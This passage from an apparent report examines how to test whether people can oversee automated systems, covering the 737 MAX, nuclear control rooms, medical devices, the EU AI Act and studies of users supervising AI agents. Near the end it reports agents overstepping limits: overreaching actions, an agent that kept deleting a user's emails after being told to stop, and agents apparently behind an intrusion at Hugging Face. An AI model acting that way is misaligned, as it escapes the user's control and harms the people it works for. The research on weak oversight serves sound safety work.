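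With so few participants, the choice of each one matters a great deal. GAMA considers airline and other working pilots the closest match to future users, but accepts company pilots in some cases. It rules out test pilots who helped develop the design or the test. It wants some participants with close to the minimum flying hours for the aircraft and, where practical, some with more than 3,000. It also suggests taking both members of a crew from the same airline, so that any confusion between them comes from the equipment rather than from differing airline procedures.

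If the test concerns one pilot's response, GAMA allows someone who knows the script to take the other seat and steer events towards the planned failure. Three to five unsuspecting pilots then each fly with this partner. The method gives the tester more control, but the partner could easily hint at what is coming. GAMA requires the authority's approval for this method.

GAMA also recommends training participants beforehand, so that nobody can blame a poor result on lack of training. It warns that training which dwells on one alert may lead pilots to expect that failure. It also warns that pilots who practise many demanding failures may lose confidence, or may use a practised response when they return to an aircraft where it is wrong.

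### The response that Boeing assumed

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had an automatic system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. On both flights, a false high reading from a sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again 5 seconds after they released them. A separate pair of cutout switches disabled the electric motor that MCAS used.

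The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake. In line with FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it with the normal controls, act immediately to relieve the force on the control column, and follow a memorised procedure if the problem continued. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined how much protection the design needed, much as a controllability rating does for a car.

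Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator. It moved the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controlled, as MCAS would have done. Pilots could see a wheel turning beside them, feel the control column get heavier and notice the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this, so the test left out the other effects the sensor would have in the cockpit. In the crashes, these effects included the captain's control column shaking to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

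According to a 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within 4 seconds. In 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

Three crews met the failure in service, and each responded differently:

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
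| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | Used the cutout switches, turned them back on, saw the problem return and switched them off again | Landed safely |
| Lion Air flight 610 | Countered MCAS more than 20 times in about 6 minutes, but not fully at the end | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 | Apparently used the cutout switches but had to keep pulling on the column; later, electric power to the stabiliser apparently came back on | 157 people died |

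The Ethiopian crew probably found the right switches and still lost the aircraft, so taking over required more than identifying the failure. They had more information than the Lion Air crews because, four months earlier, the FAA had ordered new instructions for pilots on this failure and the switches to use. Boeing could therefore no longer say that crews hadn't been told.

The 737 MAX shows how the earlier advice to group failures by what the operator notices can go wrong. To an engineer, a stabiliser that moves for no apparent reason and one that moves while several alarms go off look like the same failure, but a pilot experiences them very differently. The tester has to reproduce the cause, or at least everything it would make the operator see, hear and feel.

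A small test could well have exposed this problem. If half of all crews would have mishandled the full set of alerts, a test of three crews would have had an 88% chance of including at least one that did.

### What changed after the crashes

"The crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed," said the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt. In seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to require Boeing, and then manufacturers of other large aircraft, to consider how all the alerts together would affect pilots wherever the safety case assumed an immediate and correct response. If pilots might respond differently, manufacturers should improve the design, procedures or training. The NTSB also asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators, develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to develop standards for systems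 that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and to make such systems compulsory.

The NTSB pointed out that in 2002 a joint FAA and industry study had already called for better ways to validate human responses.

Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, activates only once per event and can't overpower a pilot pulling on the column. These changes made the aircraft depend much less on pilots responding quickly and correctly, which is probably a more reliable remedy than teaching every pilot to respond faster.

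Congress passed a certification reform law in December 2020. Slides from the FAA (2021) mention checking that manufacturers have made "realistic assumptions" about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. The agency was then starting to review published research on response times. The FAA (2024) later issued a rule to make safety assessments of aircraft systems more comprehensive and consistent. That should help, but a consistent assessment can still rest on a wrong assumption if nobody tests that assumption with pilots.

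The law also changed who evaluates pilot training for new large aircraft. FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the evaluation boards must now include airline pilots with different levels of experience, from both US and foreign carriers. These boards look mainly at what training pilots need. GAMA's advice on choosing pilots, which also came out of the 737 MAX reviews, deals more directly with failure tests, but manufacturers don't have to follow it.

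### One pilot flying while the other sleeps

Airlines and manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. The resting pilot may have to take over straight after waking. EASA commissioned the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to lead a three-year study of eMCO and of flights with a single pilot throughout.

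The researchers did the kind of work that a demonstration needs. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports simulator experiments on workload, situation awareness and decision-making during normal flight and failures. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) covers how long grogginess lasts after waking, and fatigue and boredom in the pilot who stays at the controls.

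African Pilot's *single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes the study's final verdict of June 2025, that a level of safety equal to a normal crew's "can currently not be demonstrated". According to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), current cockpit technology could not adequately reduce the risks from fatigue, drowsiness, a pilot becoming incapacitated, or having no second person to check the first. The study could reach its verdict without showing that eMCO was dangerous, because nobody could show it was as safe as the existing arrangement. HFES would treat AI in much the same way.

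Waking is a weak point. EASA's existing guidance lets a pilot take a short nap in the cockpit while the other flies, but recommends a 20-minute recovery period before the napping pilot takes control. Under eMCO, a pilot who wakes because a colleague has collapsed can't wait 20 minutes. That pilot may also have to leave a bunk, reach the cockpit and work out what has happened to both the aircraft and the colleague, whereas the drivers whom Tomzig and colleagues woke only had to move upright with their seat and take the wheel.

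In *Aeromedical concerns about extended minimum crew operations*, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) argue that data from existing long flights are not valid for predicting boredom or grogginess under eMCO, where one pilot flies alone while the other rests. Long-haul flights carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while others rest. They also point out that the pilot flying alone may need the toilet and would have to wake the other one. Takeovers would therefore happen on uneventful flights as well as in emergencies.

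EASA's *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* describes the findings as input for the agency's rulemaking on eMCO, so a manufacturer with better evidence could get the verdict reconsidered.

EASA is also preparing rules for AI itself, and in November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on making AI in aviation trustworthy. The proposal covers AI that assists a person or works with one as part of a team, and leaves more independent systems for later. It treats human factors as part of trustworthiness, alongside the quality of the data and the software. Its value as a check on human oversight will depend on whether EASA requires tests showing that pilots overrule the AI when it is wrong. If EASA accepts a description of the override button as proof that a pilot can overrule the AI, the proposal will have the same weakness as 25.1302.

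### Nuclear crews in a full simulator

Nuclear regulators learned from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that a control room can mislead its operators. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A panel light indicated only that the plant had sent the signal to close the valve, but operators took it to mean the valve was closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now reviews a company's whole process for designing a control room. The NRC's *NUREG-0711, Rev. 2* divides this process into twelve elements, including staffing, training, testing and monitoring after the plant opens. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711) Revision 3* (O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger, 2012) describes the update that replaced Revision 2.

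The test that most resembles a demonstration is integrated system validation, in which crews run the complete control room in a simulator. The NRC's method goes back to *Integrated System Validation*, a report it commissioned in the 1990s from O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues.

1. Choose the crews. They should be people qualified to run the plant, in the roles they would have on shift, with a range of experience. Nobody who designed the control room should take part.
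2. Choose the scenarios. These should include normal operation, equipment failures, accidents, and failures of the displays and controls. The method also calls for heavy workloads, sudden changes in workload, and conditions that reflect fatigue and time of day.
3. Set the criteria. Before the test, the company decides which results would count as failure, such as a crew that doesn't isolate a leak before the water falls below a certain level.
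4. Run the scenarios in a simulator that closely matches the plant. Observers record what happens to the plant, what the crew does, how well the crew understands the situation and how hard it has to work.
5. Deal with the problems. If crews miss a pass-or-fail criterion, the company has to resolve the cause before it can treat the design as validated.

The method covers more of HFES's list than any other discussed here. Unlike the FAA's compliance methods, it treats fatigue as a condition to test. It also separates the criteria that decide the result from measurements that help explain it, so the company learns if a crew saved the plant by luck, without knowing what was wrong.

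Companies can take the criteria from a safety requirement, from how crews perform in an existing control room, or from expert judgement. The control room comparison is the closest to HFES's comparison with manual operation. Expert judgement is the easiest to manipulate, especially if the company employs the experts.

The NRC also has guidance on what to do when software faults disable the plant's automatic protection. If a company relies on operators to act by hand instead, it has to estimate how much time they have and how much they need, then confirm with real crews in the simulator that they finish with time to spare. This applies the time budget described earlier in this report to manual backup actions.

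None of this quite has the force of law. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2016) explains how staff review applications and notes that "compliance with it is not required". But an applicant that departs from the plan must identify the differences and justify its alternative, so the plan is harder to ignore than a voluntary code.

### What a few crews can show

Suppose six crews each handle eight scenarios without a serious failure. The 48 successful runs aren't independent, because each crew performed eight of them, just as repeated trials with one driver aren't independent. For any one scenario, six successes in six runs are consistent with a true success rate of 61%.

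That figure is too harsh in one respect, because it is calculated as if the crews were a sample from a huge population, whereas a single reactor may have only about six. If all of them take part, the test covers everyone who will be operating the plant when it opens, so nobody has to guess about thousands of untested users, as a carmaker does. The test still doesn't show whether the same crew would succeed on another night, or whether crews hired later would do as well.

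Nuclear regulators don't rely only on crews' success rate in tests. They look for agreement between different measures and scenarios, and plants have automatic safety systems and several physical barriers in case the crew fails. This is a reasonable way to judge a design when testing hundreds of crews is impossible, but it can't establish that crews will miss only one failure in 100. A company therefore shouldn't use the test to justify putting that number into its risk calculations.

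A bigger weakness is that crews go to the simulator to practise emergencies, so they expect one. Testing at night can tire a crew, but it doesn't recreate months in which nothing has gone wrong. The results are therefore better evidence of how crews handle a failure than of how soon they would notice it on a quiet shift.

### Fifteen users of a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with a much wider range of operators, from surgeons to patients who inject themselves at home. Its main guidance on testing them, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), focuses on critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if a user does them wrongly or not at all.

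In a validation test, the manufacturer gives the finished device to people who resemble its intended users and watches them perform every critical task in realistic conditions, usually without a real patient. If the device has distinct groups of users, such as nurses and patients, each group needs at least 15 participants. The manufacturer's employees shouldn't normally take part.

The FDA wants training in the test to match what users will get in practice. It also wants a gap between training and testing, because people forget. An hour may be enough for some devices, while others need a day or more. GAMA advises training pilots until lack of training can't explain a failure. The FDA's approach is better for a device that a patient will leave unused for three months.

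Testers record mistakes, near misses and moments of difficulty, then ask participants what happened. The interviews can show that someone did the right thing by luck, or did the wrong thing because a label misled them. The manufacturer has to work out what caused each problem, how much harm it could do and whether a design change would reduce the risk.

The test has no statistical pass mark. One serious mistake by one participant can force a redesign, while several harmless ones may not. This suits a test meant to find design faults, but the outcome depends heavily on how the manufacturer explains the mistakes. If two of 15 nurses miss an alarm, the manufacturer may argue that they were careless and that the device doesn't need to change.

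The choice of 15 participants comes partly from a 2003 study by the usability researcher Laura Faulkner, in which 60 people used a program for filling in time sheets. Groups of 15 drawn from them found at least 90% of the known problems, and 97% on average. Time-sheet software is very different from a heart monitor, and the result concerns how many problems a test reveals, not how often users fail. A test with 15 participants has a 79% chance of revealing a mistake that one user in ten would make, but a 14% chance if only one in 100 would make it.

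### When the device gives advice

The critical-task approach fits an infusion pump better than an AI that reads scans. A nurse programming a pump has a list of steps, and an observer can see when she gets one wrong, but a radiologist using an AI may follow every step correctly and still accept a false result. A test will reveal this error only if the manufacturer treats noticing that the AI is wrong as a critical task and the test includes wrong AI outputs, as the Ohio State tests with nurses did.

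The FDA has moved some way towards requiring this proof. In 2021, with the British and Canadian regulators, it published principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which is to focus on how well the person and the AI perform together. Draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices asks manufacturers to explain what the AI does, how users fit into the workflow and how the device presents its information, and discusses testing whether users can understand that information. Understanding a warning about the AI's limits is useful, but many of the Volvo drivers crashed even though they had been told about their car's limits.

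The FDA discusses over-reliance most clearly in its 2022 guidance on decision-support software, which uses the term automation bias for people's tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system. The agency reasoned that this bias is more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and when the clinician has little time to consider anything else.

That reasoning affects which products the FDA regulates. By law, some decision-support software isn't a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on them. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance to be more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate. Developers of such tools can avoid device review and any validation test that comes with it. Their exemption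 depends on the clinician's ability to check the software, which is what a demonstration would measure.

Leniency may be justified for a simple tool that applies a published guideline, because the tool may help many patients and a full review could cost more than it earns. But clinicians who are able to review a recommendation may not do so properly at the end of a long shift. As a condition of the exemption, the FDA could require a small test of whether clinicians catch wrong recommendations, without reviewing the whole product.

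### What other AI developers can borrow

Several of these regulators' practices would work for almost any AI system. An independent official can watch the test, as FAA officials do. Developers can set criteria in advance and resolve every failure to meet them, as in nuclear validation. They can ask participants what they thought was happening, as the FDA expects. They can also reproduce the cause of a failure in the test, along with all the alarms it triggers.

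The sample sizes transfer much less well, because they depend on who the operators are. Airline pilots and nuclear operators need licences and regularly practise handling failures in simulators, and employers can remove those who perform badly. Someone who buys a car or installs a software agent may get no training at all, so test participants shouldn't get any either unless the developer makes training a condition of use. Pilots and plant operators also work in crews, where one member may catch a failure that another misses, so a developer can infer very little from a crew's success about how a person working alone would perform. Clinicians are trained too, but they may lose skill as they come to depend on an AI, and a test with clinicians who have only just started using it wouldn't detect that loss.

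An aircraft manufacturer can learn a lot about each pilot population that will fly its aircraft, and a nuclear plant can test nearly all its crews. A consumer AI product may have millions of users, including kinds of people its developer didn't anticipate. A test with five or 15 participants can reveal a serious problem in such a product, but is too small to show that there isn't one.

The regimes are also built for designs that change slowly. An aircraft may fly for decades with much the same cockpit, and a manufacturer needs approval for significant changes, so a test remains relevant for years. An AI developer can replace the model behind a product overnight without changing anything on the screen. The developer will be tempted to argue that the new version works like the old one, using something like the FAA's statement of similarity. That argument is fair for an identical cursor control,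 but when the model is new, the screen may be all that stays the same, and operators who have learned when to distrust the old version may look for the wrong mistakes.

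## Applying the requirement to AI advice and AI agents

When an AI system gives advice or does office work, the human operator usually takes over by making a decision rather than by using physical controls. For example, a recruiter overrules a ranking, or a programmer refuses to let a software agent delete a folder. The mistakes these operators need to catch often look like good work.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

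### What Article 14 requires

The company that develops a high-risk system, known as the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. It has to enable those people to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too heavily
- interpret the output correctly
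- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a safe halt.

Oversight must also reduce the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a provider can't assume every operator will follow the instructions. This resembles HFES's demand for realistic conditions, although Article 14 doesn't mention tiredness or competing tasks.

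The second item on the list names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias. But Article 14 requires only that operators can remain aware of the bias, and awareness is weak protection, as the crashes among trained Volvo drivers showed. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may try to meet the duty just by telling operators that the bias exists. They also see a risk that providers will protect themselves by making a system express so much doubt that operators reject sound output. A demonstration that counted needless interventions would reveal this problem.

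For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check catches fewer errors when both people see the same persuasive output. Suppose each person would accept 20% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept 4%. If one false match in ten looked right to everybody, and each person still accepted 20% overall, both would accept about 11%.

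Article 14 doesn't require a test with people. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it implies some kind of assessment, because the requirement for effective oversight means little if nobody checks whether the measures work. The details are left to harmonised standards, the technical specifications that help companies comply with the Act, which were still being drafted in July 2025. Laux and Ruschemeier wrote that month that the "gold standard" could be testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias. They expected lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require anything so costly, and suggested a checklist verified by psychologists as an alternative. Unless the standards require a test, a provider may be able to comply with documents alone.

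### Who would run the demonstration

Article 26 of the Act requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the Act explicitly gives only the provider a duty concerning automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this division doesn't match the causes of the bias, because the provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, staffing and much of the training. They argue that deployers should share the duty.

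A demonstration would need to involve both the provider and the deployer. Suppose the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants shows that recruiters catch enough of its mistakes when they review 20 applications an hour. An employer that makes its recruiters review 60 an hour can't rely on that result. The provider should publish the workload, session length and training used in the test. The deployer should stay within those conditions or test its own staff.

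A system on the Act's list can be exempt from Article 14 if its provider decides that it isn't high-risk, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act doesn't set standards for the person doing the review, who may still rely too heavily on the AI. Like the FDA's exemption for decision-support software, this exemption depends on a human ability that nobody has to prove.

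### Replacing a checklist with a trial

Langer and colleagues take their sample checklist items straight from Article 14. One is that the operator "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs". The alternative is a trial in which operators monitor the system for a set time, while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the AI's decisions accurately. For the tool that ranks job applicants, the two approaches might compare like this:

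| Checklist item | Trial that would replace it |
|---|---|
| The operator knows about the tendency to overtrust AI | Recruiters review a normal day's rankings, some of which are wrong. Count the wrong rankings they accept, and compare their decisions with those of recruiters working without the tool. |
| The operator's training covers the system's limits | Include applications in a format the tool misreads, without pointing them out. Count how many the recruiters notice. |
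| There is a stop button | While the recruiters are busy, the tool starts preparing rejection emails for the wrong people. Count how many it would have sent before someone stopped it. |

An auditor could tick the first item after recruiters watch a five-minute video. If the trial shows that they accept as many wrong rankings as recruiters who didn't watch it, the tick is worthless. Setting the pass mark in advance also makes it harder to justify poor oversight afterwards.

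### Proving automation bias after harm occurs

If no trial was run beforehand, someone harmed by a decision may have to prove afterwards that automation bias affected it. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this is difficult because establishing a bias usually takes many decisions, and re-enacting the process as an experiment would probably be too slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on experts, who might check time stamps for signs that the operator wasn't paying attention.

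Courts may not know what the right decision was, either. Suppose a tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% the provider set as its fairness threshold. But the operator may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context. If the operator accepts the shortlist, it is hard to tell whether they relied too heavily on the tool or exercised reasonable judgement.

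A demonstration avoids much of this difficulty because the tester plants the errors and observes many people. It can show how often operators with the same screen and workload accept a wrong answer, though it can't prove what happened in a particular case. The tester should plant errors that any competent reviewer would recognise, such as a ranking that ignores an applicant's degree. Such a trial provides little evidence about how operators handle disputed questions of fairness.

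In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which Langer and colleagues cite when they discuss trials, Ben Green proposes that government agencies justify using an algorithm and show evidence for the planned form of oversight. The public would review both before the agency could adopt the algorithm. HFES would put a similar burden on developers. A new form of oversight has no track record, but an agency can test it on past cases, where the participants' decisions don't affect anyone.

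### Checking an agent's work

AI agents are programs that carry out many steps by themselves, such as writing and running code or filling in web forms. Article 14 applies to an agent only if the agent is part of a high-risk system, but developers rely on users to supervise other agents too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) observes that users of coding agents must check both the code and the actions the agent takes while writing it.

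*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on checking the code. In the study, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a defect that made the built-in checks fail, and in two it contained a silent defect, which the checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

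Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. Most of them did some checking, but it often missed the point:

| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Worked on a task with a silent defect | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the built-in checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
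| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects in different ways. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal the error, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance instead of zero.

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time participants took was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

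Participants fixed 39% of silent defects on average, but the rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after they had seen their earlier results. The 28% figure is probably closer to how often people who don't suspect a trap would fix such defects, although some participants had already seen the agent fail visibly. Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so neither 28% nor 51% is a general detection rate. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more carefully if more depended on the result.

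A visible failure may make users more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive, but testers should avoid planting an error straight after an obvious one.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to find how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out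 the correct answer.

In the third study, participants judged finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers. They used either the agent's ordinary log or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They judged 73% of answers correctly with the log and 77% with the new display, but the difference wasn't meaningful. When they accepted a wrong answer, however, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the log. A developer who asked only how confident users felt might have counted this as an improvement.

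### Approving without checking

Many agents ask permission before they run a command, change a file or spend money. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes the result in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* as approval fatigue, in which users "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The company has better evidence from a study of 1,053 paid testers. One request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

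Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it benefited from showing that people handle those requests badly. The testers worked on an artificial project where they had little to lose. Even so, careful users would have to refuse dangerous commands seven times as often as these testers did to reach a 95% refusal rate.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the permission request didn't make clear what the action would do. The reports can't show how much harm users prevented by refusing requests.

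Operators who approve every action may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching for signs of trouble instead of judging every step, so a test should count interruptions as well as refusals. Practitioners interviewed or surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adjusted how closely they watched an agent based on the risk and their trust in the agent, but also on how tired they were and how much time they had.

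Letting users set rules in advance, which seems like a way to reduce the number of requests, had disappointing results in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

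The third group received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that judged every action. These participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. The agent carried out 148 overreaching actions in this group, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. A developer can't assume that fewer requests will lead to better decisions.

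### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

Approval habits may also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period.

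The researchers interpret this mainly as declining scrutiny, but they had no direct measure of code quality. If the agents had improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of their code and comment less. Reviewers weren't simply approving everything, since most late reviews still didn't end in approval. To tell whether the code improved or the checking weakened, a tester would have to plant similar defects early and late.

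Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users must do their own work while approving actions, judging results and foreseeing consequences. The agent produces information faster than they can review it. As they delegate more, they get less practice in the skills needed to catch its mistakes, much as Bainbridge described in process plants. The paper adds that developers may use approvals to train later versions of an agent. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could make agents sound more confident without making them more accurate.

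Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They accept that better displays and explanations would help, but argue that these can also increase misplaced trust. The third browser-agent study supports this last point.

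Their evidence for long-term loss of skill is less conclusive. It includes users' own accounts and early research on people who write essays with AI. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects. Programming skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The study had 36 participants and could easily have missed a gradual loss of skill, but developers shouldn't assume that experience with an agent makes people better at supervising it.

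### What changes in the test

A demonstration for an agent needs the same elements as one for a car, but in different forms. A tester can lower participants' vigilance by having them approve a long series of harmless requests. The competing task is the user's other work, since people use agents partly to free themselves to do something else. Several participants in the first browser-agent study said they wanted to leave the agent running and review its work later.

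An agent asks for permission in the same way whether an action is safe or dangerous, so a permission request, unlike a takeover request, isn't a sign of trouble. A request to take a dangerous action is therefore still a silent failure unless something in it warns the user.

If the agent waits for an answer, the time budget is as long as the user likes, though an impatient user may take less. If it doesn't wait, the budget can be shorter than the time needed to read what it is doing. Suppose an agent takes a step every 5 seconds and writes 100 words about each one. A person who reads 240 words a minute needs 25 seconds per step. If the agent does something harmful at step 60, five minutes into the task, a user who reads everything in order will finish reading about it 20 minutes after it happens. The user can't fix this by being more diligent, so the developer has to make the agent pause before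 actions that users can't undo.

The developer also cannot assume that users will be able to stop the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. A demonstration should therefore include a case in which the participant has to stop an agent that is already acting. Organisations can also notice problems late. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably carried out an intrusion that began on 11 July at the AI platform Hugging Face.

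### A two-hour trial with planted errors

Suppose a company wants to show that office staff can supervise an agent that handles invoices, files and email. Judging from its records, users should refuse or correct about one in 40 items the agent presents for review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to check whether a user is still paying attention, and the company can build a trial on this idea.

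1. Recruit 60 people who have used the agent at work for several months, because new users haven't had time to form habits.
2. Give each person a two-hour session in a copy of a normal workspace, where nothing they approve takes effect. The agent presents 120 items, about one a minute.
3. Give them a report to write during the same two hours, and pay them extra for finishing it accurately.
4. Plant three errors among the 120 items, to match the rate in normal use. The agent asks to delete the only copy of some records, asks to send an email that the user wanted only as a draft, and presents an invoice total that leaves out a refund.
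5. Place one error in the first 20 minutes, one near the middle and one in the last 20 minutes. Vary the order so that each error appears equally often in each position.
6. Count a success only if the participant refuses, corrects or stops the action before the harm would have become permanent. If the product offers automatic approval, let participants use it, and keep those who do in the results.
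7. Ask participants afterwards what they noticed and why they responded as they did.

The company should decide beforehand that the last 20 minutes will count towards the pass mark, since it allows people to work with the agent for that long. These results are invented:

| | First 20 minutes | Middle | Last 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 60 (75%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 27 of 60 (45%) |
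| Harmless items refused | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Median time per item | 14 s | 8 s | 5 s |

The agent would fall short of any reasonable pass mark. A 20-minute test would have given a catch rate of 75%, which is much too high for a two-hour session, where the average user misses 1.2 of the three errors. If 1,000 employees each do one such session a day, they will miss about 1,200 errors daily.

In a signal detection analysis, most of the decline comes from participants becoming more willing to approve items, and only a little from a reduced ability to tell good items from bad. The time they spent on each item is consistent with this. A 50-word item takes about 12 seconds to read, so by the end most participants were approving items too quickly to have read them in full.

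For HFES's comparison with manual operation, another group would handle the same invoices, files and emails by hand while writing the same report. This group would probably finish fewer tasks in two hours, so the tester should compare harmful mistakes per completed task. Otherwise, the agent could look more dangerous only because it does more work.

Three errors per session would be far too many to test how users handle a failure that happens once in 10,000 items. A user who reviews 60 items an hour would see such a failure about once in 170 hours, or roughly once a month in a full-time job. The company should instead plant a single error near the end of each session and recruit a separate group for each kind of error, as in the tests of drivers.

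## After the test: redesign, retesting and checks in service

A developer whose system fails a demonstration should first find out why the operators failed. A louder alarm won't help operators who noticed the failure at once but ran out of time. The developer has six options, which it makes sense to consider in order of how much they disrupt the product: making the failure easier to notice, giving the operator more time, having the system make itself safe, restricting the system's use, changing the operator's task, or not releasing the system.

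### Changing the system

In Recommendation 8, HFES asks for "salient and timely alerts" whenever an operator has to intervene. An alert draws the operator's attention to a failure that would otherwise be silent, but something has to detect the failure first. If a car's main sensors miss a stationary vehicle, the alert has to come from an independent source, such as a second sensor.

In the earlier example, operators handled 98% of announced failures and 70% of silent ones. If all the failures were silent and a second sensor now alerts operators to 80% of them, the share handled rises from 70% to 92%. The gain could be smaller, because operators who are used to being alerted may watch less closely. If they handled only half of the remaining silent failures, the total would be 88%. The retest therefore has to include both announced and silent failures.

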